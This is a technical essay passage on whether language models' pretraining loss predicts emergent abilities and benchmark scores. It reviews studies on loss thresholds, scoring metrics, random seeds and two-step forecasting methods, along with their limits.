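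Developers usually lower the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as training goes on. A copy saved halfway through a long run was still training at a high learning rate, so it might behave differently from a finished model with the same loss. The 28 smaller models provide a check on this because each had its own complete learning-rate schedule. Their scores also largely fell on common curves. But none of them scored clearly above chance on the four hard sets, so the evidence for a threshold at 2.2 comes from only three training runs. Scores from those runs also bend on three BIG-Bench tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported emergence.

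Results from other model families support the common curve. Pythia is a family of open models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Pythia models of different sizes follow the same curve on each of six fairly easy tests. Llama models mostly do too, except that the largest, with 65 billion parameters, did worse than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues read the Llama figures off published charts and think that smoothing of the curves may explain the exception. Neither family can be used to test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta did not publish Llama's scores on those tests over the course of training.

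Du and colleagues acknowledge that the loss value of 2.2 also holds only for their text and tokenizer. They tested the models only by prompting, and mention work by Hong Liu and colleagues in which models with equal loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

### Defining emergence by loss

From these results, Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They put this into a formula, in which the score is rescaled so that guessing earns zero:

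$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss L falls. The older definition follows as a special case. If all the models in a family are trained on the same amount of text, a larger model has a lower loss, so a threshold in loss becomes a threshold in size, as in each row of the first table.

The formula doesn't require a jump, since the function f can start from zero at the threshold and climb slowly, which is roughly what the measured curves do. Emergence in this sense means that the score stays flat until loss falls to the threshold, then starts to rise. Du and colleagues stress that nobody can therefore predict the ability by extending the trend from models with higher loss.

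The formula also makes the score depend on loss alone, which is the strong form of the claim for loss. A model family whose larger models gained an ability at a different loss from its smaller ones would contradict the formula.

### The same pattern in OPT

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had already found much the same thing in OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used checkpoints from models of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a far wider range than Du and colleagues used. All six models were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt.

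The average scores of the six model sizes overlapped closely when plotted against perplexity. At equal compute, the smaller models did better than the larger ones, apart from the very smallest, because they had been trained on more text. At equal numbers of training tokens, the larger models did better. Size therefore looks like an advantage or a disadvantage depending on what is held fixed, and it makes little difference at equal perplexity.

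Xia and colleagues selected six tasks on which scores rise suddenly with model size and 12 on which they rise steadily. Accuracy on the first six climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.08. This is close to 2.2, but the similarity probably means little because the two research groups used different text and tokenizers.

OPT also provides a counterexample. Xia and colleagues generated text by choosing words to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned much higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but odd, such as a story in which the narrator wakes her husband to find herself still asleep. Models became better at predicting such text early in training. Larger models later became worse at it, while the smallest did not reach that later stage. Loss on this text tracked overall perplexity less closely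 than loss on other generated text did, and Xia and colleagues conclude that models with the same perplexity do not make entirely identical predictions. The strong form of the claim therefore fails for at least some behavior even within one training recipe, though the text was constructed to bring out the difference.

### How a small fall in loss can hide a new ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 2,000 is the result of a step of arithmetic, and that a model learns to do these steps while its predictions of everything else stay the same (the numbers are invented):

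| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the other 1,999 tokens | 2.200 | 2.200 |
| Probability given to the correct result | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the arithmetic token | 4.605 | 0.105 |
| Average loss | 2.2012 | 2.1990 |
| Chance of getting five steps right in a row | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

As the average loss falls by 0.1%, the model goes from solving almost no five-step problems to solving most of them. Before 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models typically fell by 0.022 a year, about ten times as much.

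This explains how an ability could appear while the loss barely moves, but not why models of different sizes should gain it at the same loss. To do so, they would have to learn things in roughly the same order, so that the average loss indicates how far along they are. Xia and colleagues found evidence of such an order. Larger models had also finished learning the tokens that a small OPT model had finished learning after a tenth of its training. These were mostly prepositions, punctuation and the like. When the researchers plotted losses on selected groups of tokens against overall perplexity, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped.

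Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer a reason for the order. A model has a limited capacity to store information, and training pushes it to spend that capacity wherever it lowers the average loss most. Say that a fraction r of the training text consists of biographies and the rest is ordinary web text. One more unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers their loss by k, and so lowers the average by rk. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a power law, cM^(−a), then spending the unit there lowers the average by the amount on the right:

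$$r\,k \;>\; (1-r)\,a\,c\,M^{-a-1}$$

This is a simplified version of their argument. In a small model the right side is larger, and all the capacity goes to web text. As M grows, adding capacity for web text helps less, and at some size the biographies become the better use of capacity. Each biography is worth about as much as any other, so the model starts to memorize many of them at once.

Gu and colleagues saw this when they trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 made-up biographies, and then asked for details such as a person's birthplace. At a fixed mixture, accuracy stayed near zero up to some model size and then rose quickly to above 60%. The same happened when they held the size fixed and raised the share of biographies. With 1.28 million biographies to learn, models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies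 made up 30% of the mixture and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the allocation of capacity as a mechanism behind thresholds in loss.

If that is right, a shared threshold is plausible only for models trained on the same data mixture. The critical size in the inequality depends on r, so if two developers include different shares of mathematics in their training text, their models would gain mathematical ability at different losses on ordinary prose.

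### Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the threshold

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most emergent abilities are an illusion of the scoring. (Schaeffer and Koyejo also wrote the 2026 study of tokenizers.) Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and the model's loss on each is ℓ, the chance of getting all of them right is

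$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-k\ell}$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 50% gets a ten-token answer entirely right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token it succeeds about 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long while and then rises quickly. A score that gives partial credit would show the steady improvement.

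This objection applies to loss as much as to size. If it is correct, Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 mostly reflects the marking scheme rather than the models. They therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One of these, the probability that the model gives to the correct option, showed the same bend.

The other metric is the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used themselves. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, as the objection predicts, but Du and colleagues argue that the models were only learning to spread probability more evenly across the options, not to answer the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though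 neither uses the content of the question. The models' scores didn't fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

Xia and colleagues had sided with the skeptics, partly because the perplexity of correct answers improved smoothly on nearly all the BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that this is the wrong measure because the incorrect options were also becoming more probable. A model's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't improve if its probabilities for all four options rise tenfold. In Xia and colleagues' data, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options began to separate only near the end of the curve.

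For the exam questions, the threshold still appears with continuous scores. Du and colleagues report such scores only for the two exam sets, so the bends in the curves for the mathematical word problems, GSM8K and its Chinese translation, could still be largely an effect of the scoring. The argument that scoring produces apparent thresholds is most convincing for tests like these, because a word problem needs a chain of correct steps but earns credit only for the final answer.

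The exam results may also reflect models first having to learn how multiple-choice questions work. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the jump on MMLU comes after a model has learned the format. A model with a loss of 2.3 could know a lot of history but be unable to show it by picking a letter. The early improvement on RACE, which has a similar format, suggests that this isn't the full explanation.

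### When random seeds decide

Training involves chance, because a random seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. A model may therefore cross a loss threshold without gaining the ability, even though a threshold suggests that every model that crosses it will. Most studies train only one model of each size, so researchers can't tell whether a result reflects the model's capability or its seed.

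Some recent work does find stable loss thresholds. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) repeats Du and colleagues' analysis on small models and an artificial task of recalling earlier sequences. Larger models gained the abilities after fewer training examples, but all sizes gained one of them at a loss of around 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1. However, in one version of the test, the smallest model gained the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a large difference relative to these thresholds.

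In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models either could do the longer sums or mostly could not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size would see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

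They found the same split in a language model. Training 80 large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random numbers, and trained it further on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random seeds. When questions made up 10% of the text, some models scored near 0% because they failed to give a valid option, and others scored 25% or more. At 5%, most models failed, and above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded with every seed at 10%.

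The models' loss on MMLU answers, a continuous measure, also formed separate groups, so the split was not an effect of scoring. Their pretraining loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak. The models that failed could all have been in the upper half of that distribution, but its shape would not have shown that there were two kinds of model.

Another of their experiments, in which small models learned to turn statements into questions, shows how this can happen. "The dog that is barking can swim" should become "Can the dog that is barking swim?", but a model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The question examples in the training text fitted both rules, so the loss on them could not favor either rule. On sentences where the two rules gave different questions, most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule every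 time and some applied the wrong one every time, although the models differed only in their random seed.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models as abilities appeared. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated string, such as predicting 9 after "1 … 9 1 … 8". All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this. Some of the smaller models never did, and the other small ones learned it at widely different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

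In each case the probability of the correct token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Over the same interval, some of the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use in making a prediction, also changed. They went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the previous token or the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later attention patterns of the 16 most important heads on the earlier checkpoint, which recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the jump is a real change in the model.

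This is compatible with Xia and colleagues' finding that even the sudden BIG-Bench tasks improved smoothly over the course of training, because Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one question at a time. If a model learns to answer each of a test's thousand questions abruptly but at a different moment, its total score rises smoothly, so a smooth benchmark curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes in what the model can do.

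Seed dependence does not refute the strong form of the claim for loss, because that claim is about probabilities. Suppose that half of all models with a loss of 2.1 can do long addition, whether they have one billion parameters or a hundred billion. Knowing a model's size would then not improve a prediction based on its loss, but a developer still could not tell from the loss whether its own model can add. To find out whether the success rate is the same at every size, researchers would need to train many seeds at several sizes and compare them at equal loss. Gu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it is, since a small model failed to learn the biographies however long it trained.

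The random seed may matter less for the largest models, which usually succeeded with every seed in these experiments. But the tasks were easy for models of that size. A frontier model is always near the limit of its abilities on some tasks, and a developer trains it only once.

### OpenAI's milestones

Pachocki's case for loss includes a list that pairs OpenAI's losses on its own code with what its models could do. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives the list as follows:

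| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | effective reasoning in a written chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solving mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | new abilities that nobody can yet name or test for |

The last row is a forecast. The others describe models that OpenAI had already built.

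The list is weaker evidence than Du and colleagues' curves that abilities depend on loss. Du and colleagues measured the same abilities in many models at many losses, whereas each row here describes what people noticed about one model or a few. OpenAI's newer models mostly have lower losses and were trained with more compute, so a list with compute or release date in the left column would look about as convincing.

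In one case the axes give different results, and loss predicts capability poorly. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If post-training only harnesses what pretraining has produced, as Pachocki thinks, the ability to reason was latent in GPT-4 at a loss of 0.91, and OpenAI didn't make full use of it until its later o-series models. This may well be true, but then the list shows the loss at which an ability became possible, which we learn only after somebody has found the right post-training, perhaps years later.

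Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the loss floor of the test text, and that near the floor a tiny fall in loss might bring a large gain in intelligence. We therefore can't use the rows to predict how much ability the next 0.05 drop in loss will bring.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People can always match abilities to losses after seeing what each model can do, which is different from predicting them in advance. Du and colleagues' work supports him on this point, since they define an emergent ability as one that nobody can foresee by extending the trend from weaker models. Xia and colleagues saw smoother curves but also thought the learning curve of any particular task remained hard to predict.

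Loss does allow a more limited forecast. After one model has shown an ability, a developer who keeps the recipe fixed can use a scaling law to estimate which other combinations of model size and training text will reach the same loss. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold at a loss of 2.2, so one could have estimated when the 32-billion-parameter model would cross it. Researchers have also fitted curves to scores that were already rising and extended them. Neither method works for abilities that no model has shown yet, which are the most important ones to anticipate when setting a safety limit.

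The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't help settle the matter, because almost any new ability would fulfill it. A testable prediction would specify the ability, the test and the range of loss before any model reached that range. OpenAI could publish such predictions before each training run.

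## Predicting task scores from compute by way of loss

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well before they train it, but test scores are harder to forecast. In 2024, several research groups tried to predict scores in two steps, first estimating the loss that a planned model would reach and then the score that corresponds to that loss. This is a demanding test of loss as a measure of capability, because it requires a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet.

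### The two-step method

The method works as follows:

1. Train a series of small models and fit a curve for their loss against compute, or against parameters and training tokens.
2. Test the same models on the task and fit a curve for their scores against their loss.
3. Put the large model's planned compute into the loss curve, and the resulting loss into the score curve.

The loss curve is usually a power law with a floor,

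$$L(C) = E + \lambda\, C^{-\eta}$$

or the Chinchilla law, if the models differ in how many tokens they get per parameter. For scores, researchers use one of two shapes. In the exponential version, the error rate falls away from a ceiling ε as the loss falls:

$$\text{error}(L) = \varepsilon - \kappa\, e^{-\gamma L}$$

The logistic version is an S-shaped curve for accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = c + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

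Here c is the score from guessing, a is how far accuracy can rise above it, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k is the steepness. The S shape makes sense for a multiple-choice test, where weak models score near chance and strong ones answer nearly every question correctly.

L can be pretraining loss, which is measured on general text, or the loss on the correct answers to the test's own questions, often called task loss. Task loss is closer to what the test measures, but it requires questions with known answers and a separate loss curve for every test. A good forecast that uses task loss is not evidence that pretraining loss predicts scores.

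### The forecasts of 2024

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted task scores from loss on general web text, using the exponential curve. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. Many of the models were overtrained, with far more than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Using models trained with 300 times less compute, they forecast the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens with an error of 0.7%.

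They then used a twentieth of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's training compute to forecast its average error rate on 17 tasks. Depending on the dataset, the forecasts missed by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true error rate. The forecast for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model missed by 3.6%, so the 0.05% result was probably partly luck.

Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model predicts what happens next in a short scene, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate. Averaging over many tasks helps because overestimates on some cancel underestimates on others. Gadre and colleagues also selected the 17 tasks from 46 by requiring a model with about 154 million parameters to beat chance by 10 points. That is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it leaves out abilities that small models lack.

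Meta used task loss and the logistic curve to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small models behind the loss curve took at most 10²² operations each to train, and the large one took 3.8 × 10²⁵. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive for a 3,800-fold gap in compute. However, Meta also fitted the score curve to the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones, so its data already covered more of the S shape. The result is also for a single benchmark.

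Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast scores on individual tasks more systematically in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 1 to 10 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

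The tests were multiple-choice questions, but the models didn't have to name a letter. The evaluator calculated the model's loss on the full text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. Bhagia and colleagues made the forecasts both through task loss and through loss on C4, a collection of web text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forecasts missed the true accuracy by this many percentage points:

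| Test | Questions | By way of task loss | By way of loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Loss on web text predicted scores better than task loss on average, and did so again for the 13-billion-parameter model (an error of 3.5 points against 4.2). Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as a general rule. It did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions and so the least noise, and they suspect that loss on web text works partly because the text overlaps in subject with some of the tests. Even so, ordinary pretraining loss was competitive with a measure made for each test.

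### How a small error in loss grows

Forecasts of scores can miss badly even when the forecast of loss is good, because the score curve can be steep. Take a four-choice test on which accuracy rises from 25% to 95% along a logistic curve with a steepness of 20 per nat (the numbers are invented). The slope at the midpoint is a quarter of the rise times the steepness:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 20}{4} = 3.5 \text{ per nat}$$

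An error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss therefore shifts the predicted accuracy by about 7 points. This is a realistic error, since 0.7% of a loss of 2.8 is also 0.02. Elsewhere on the curve the same error does less harm:

| Loss compared with the midpoint | Accuracy | Shift if the predicted loss is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 above | 25.2% | +0.1 points |
| 0.2 above | 26.3% | +0.6 |
| 0.1 above | 33.3% | +3.4 |
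| at the midpoint | 60.0% | +6.9 |
| 0.1 below | 86.7% | +2.5 |
| 0.2 below | 93.7% | +0.4 |

Real curves of task score against loss vary a lot in steepness. In Bhagia and colleagues' fits, which measure loss per byte, an error of 0.02 in loss at the steepest point changes the predicted score by 4.7 points on HellaSwag but only 1 point on CommonsenseQA. When they tried a different measure of loss that takes wrong answers into account, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, rose from chance to 83% as the measure fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

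The table also shows why small models' scores provide so little information about the curve. A model 0.2 nats above the midpoint scores 26.3%. On a 1,000-question test, the standard error at that score is about 1.4 points, so the researcher can't tell this model from one that guesses.

Better measurement would not solve the problem. Far above the midpoint, the logistic formula is almost exactly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx c + a\,e^{kL_0}\,e^{-kL}$$

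The height a and the midpoint L₀ appear only in the product $a\,e^{kL_0}$, so data from this part of the curve can't determine them separately. For example, the curve that rises to 95% is nearly the same here as one that rises only to 60% but has its midpoint 0.035 nats higher. The two differ by 0.02 points at 0.2 nats above the first curve's midpoint, and by 0.9 points at 0.1 nats above it, which is still less than the standard error on 1,000 questions. For a large model with a much lower loss, they differ by 35 points.

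A researcher can assume that accuracy will eventually get close to 100%, as Bhagia and colleagues do by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. This sets the height of the fitted curve, but the midpoint then depends on the estimated steepness, which is also unclear from small models that score near chance.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, has a loss 0.2 nats above the midpoint, on the flat part of the curve. Under the Chinchilla law with its published constants and 20 tokens per parameter, reaching the midpoint takes about 5 times as much compute, and getting 0.2 nats below it takes about 50 times as much. A researcher who can use only 1% or 2% of the large model's compute on any one small model would see only scores near 25%, while the large model would score 94%.

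When Gadre and colleagues fitted the score curve without their strongest small model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the error of their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Fitting the score curve took about ten times as much computing time as fitting the loss curve, mostly because of that model.

When Bhagia and colleagues asked models to answer with a letter, the usual format for testing large models, their small models' scores stayed flat at about chance, so there was no curve to fit. They instead used checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and the first quarter of the 13-billion-parameter model's. With these they forecast the final MMLU scores to within half a point, but by then they had used much of the compute. Although both models were trained on the same mixture of text, their scores followed different curves against task loss, so each needed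 its own fit.

### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice accuracy is also hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this difficulty through the calculation of the score. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives 0.5 to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases, so a loss of 0.92 nats doesn't determine whether the model gets the question right.

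Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on 12 benchmarks. For every question they calculated how strongly a model's result correlates with its training compute, and repeated this at each stage of the calculation:

- They started with the log probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.
- Next they divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the options. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 dropped to about 40%.
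- Finally they scored each answer as right or wrong, which weakened the correlations further.

Most of the drop in predictability thus comes when the wrong options enter the calculation. Their probabilities also tended to rise with compute, as in Xia and colleagues' data, but they varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability for the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these variations don't cancel out over many questions. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another matters only if either was close to overtaking the correct one.

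The Brier score did little to repair this, since it also depends on the wrong options.

An obvious remedy is to forecast a loss that includes the wrong options, the measure that was so steep on PIQA. Bhagia and colleagues tried this. Given the measure's true value, they could predict accuracy somewhat better than from ordinary task loss, with an average error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But the measure itself was harder to forecast on some tests, and the complete forecasts got worse. On MMLU, the error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.6 points to 9.0.

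I think multiple-choice scores can still be predicted, since forecasts for MMLU came within about a point. But because of the wrong answer options, researchers can't work out the score curve from the loss alone and have to fit it to data separately for each test.

### How many tasks follow a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen 17, and sorted the results by shape. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, went up and then down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

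The 39% figure is easy to overinterpret because none of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues also looked for trends that become straight lines after a simple transformation, so they counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular even though a logistic curve could describe it after the fact. Still, the result shows that researchers should check whether a new task follows a simple curve rather than assume it does.

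Seemingly minor choices also changed the shape. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved cleanly in another group's, which had used a different number of answer options among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the other group's models because their losses covered too narrow a range. Across the wider range of Gadre and colleagues' models, a trend appeared. The text used to measure the loss mattered too: switching from web text to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a test of conversational question answering. (Training data can shift the whole curve.)

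### Going straight from compute to scores

If the score curve causes so much trouble, a researcher could leave out loss and fit scores to compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training runs, of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. Their formula has only two constants to fit for each test:

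$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing earns zero. They fitted the formula to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more. The direct forecasts missed by 1.5 percentage points on average. Two-step forecasts through task loss missed by 4.4 points with a straight line as the score curve and 4.7 with a logistic curve. (Another of their tables gives 2.0 points for the direct formula, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.)

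Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger forecasting error to compounding, because the score curve amplifies mistakes in the predicted loss, as in the calculation above. They write that the two-step curves often fit the small models better and still forecast worse. In their figures, however, the direct formula fits better on average. It accounts for 98.6% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to, compared with 94.3% and 97.4% for the two-step versions. Some of the two-step method's larger error may therefore come from its poorer fit.

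More importantly, all the models in this comparison were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute almost completely determined their loss, and predicting task scores from compute by way of loss only added another curve to fit.

Krajewski and colleagues also have a direct formula for families with varying ratios, which has the same form as the Chinchilla law without the floor:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

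Its average error was 1.8 points on models held out from the fit, which included the largest and the most overtrained. So a researcher who knows N and D can account for overtraining without measuring loss, at least within one training recipe. However, the direct method is still limited by the flat part of the curve, where scores are near chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out of their fits any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that differs between tests.

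Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about skipping the loss, because their one-step forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average. But their one-step formula had seven constants, and they had only the ladder's 16 finished models to fit it to. Their result is better evidence that a complicated formula is hard to fit to very little data than that forecasts need the loss.

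Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, isolated the error in converting loss to task scores by using the true loss instead of a forecast. Logistic curves still missed the scores by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. Their error was about four times as large on models from other families as on new runs of the models they were fitted to.

Their alternative is a small neural network that uses data from the first 20% of a training run to predict the scores for the rest. Its inputs are the earlier scores and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text, and its predictions were off by 1.99 points. Hu and colleagues also trained one version on the earlier scores and the average probability, and another on the earlier scores alone. The scores-only version did better than the version with the average on eight of ten standard tests. The average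 apparently added little, whereas the individual probabilities did help, which fits the idea that averaging hides which things a model has learned. But the network predicts the rest of a run that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting the scores of a model many times larger.

### When the detour through loss helps

Predicting scores by way of loss lets researchers use more data. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their score curves to about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 training runs, because unfinished models fell on roughly the same curve as finished ones. This gives a developer who can train only a few models a much better estimate of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues could skip the loss step because they had trained far more models.

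The method is also more useful once the large model is in training, because the developer can measure the loss instead of forecasting it, leaving only the error of the score curve. Before training, its usefulness depends on how far the loss curve must be extrapolated. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted loss curves to different samples of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely. Small models also need careful tuning. With 16 combinations of training settings per model size, the researchers could barely make out a loss curve, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

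They therefore suggest using loss for the more modest purpose of choosing between two network designs. A developer can train both on the same data and pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without forecasting any scores. This relies on models with equal loss having equal abilities when the data is fixed, which Lourie and colleagues checked on a few easy tests. The method avoids the steep score curve, but it doesn't predict what the chosen model will be able to do.

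Predicting a large model's task score by way of loss is worthwhile if the small models score well above chance, the large model will use the same data, and the small models either vary in tokens per parameter or are few in number. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant and many finished models are available, fitting scores directly to compute is simpler, and it was more accurate in Krajewski and colleagues' test. Neither method works if the small models score at chance.

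Most of the evidence comes from fairly easy tests of base models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tried the earlier methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming. Small models mostly can't do such tasks, and large ones often need post-training to do them well, so a forecast from pretraining loss would have to account for both.

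## Why models with equal loss can perform differently

Loss can be used to predict scores only if models with the same loss score about the same. Du and colleagues found that they do when one team varies only model size and the amount of training text. Other researchers have changed the optimizer, the architecture or the training text, and found that each change can make models with equal loss score differently before any post-training. The differences range from barely visible to very large, and they depend on the task.

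### Different solutions with the same loss

A network with millions of parameters can reach the same loss at many different settings of those parameters. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether it matters which of these settings training arrives at. To make sure that the losses were really equal, they trained models until the loss could hardly fall any further. That isn't feasible with real text, so they generated artificial text from rules whose exact probabilities they could calculate:

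- sentences from a random grammar, with a lowest possible loss of 3.196
- sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes at random (3.758)
- text sampled from one of Meta's OPT models, restricted to 2,000 common tokens (1.865)

The models were small, with 2 million to 730 million parameters. They also learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, as Google's BERT does, rather than to predict the next word.

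Liu and colleagues mostly tested the finished models with a linear probe. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier to read some property of the sentence from the model's internal numbers, such as the grammatical category of a phrase. They made three comparisons at equal loss:

- **Longer training.** When they kept training after the loss had converged, accuracy on the tests went on rising, by 1.6% on the grammar text and 4.0% on the hidden Markov text.
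- **Larger models.** Among models that had all reached nearly the lowest possible loss, larger ones did better with the probe. The gains were 6.9% on the grammar text, 4.5% on the hidden Markov text and 2.0% on the OPT text.
- **Different training algorithms.** They trained one transformer with 235 million parameters normally and another with an extra objective designed to spoil its test results. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but probe accuracy was 89.9% for the normal model and 83.1% for the spoiled one. On a harder task the scores were 49.2% and 42.3%, and there even a normal model with 9 million parameters beat the spoiled one.

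They also ran the probe on the correct probabilities themselves, as if a model had stored them in a large lookup table. Such a model would have the lowest possible loss, yet the probe scored only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks.

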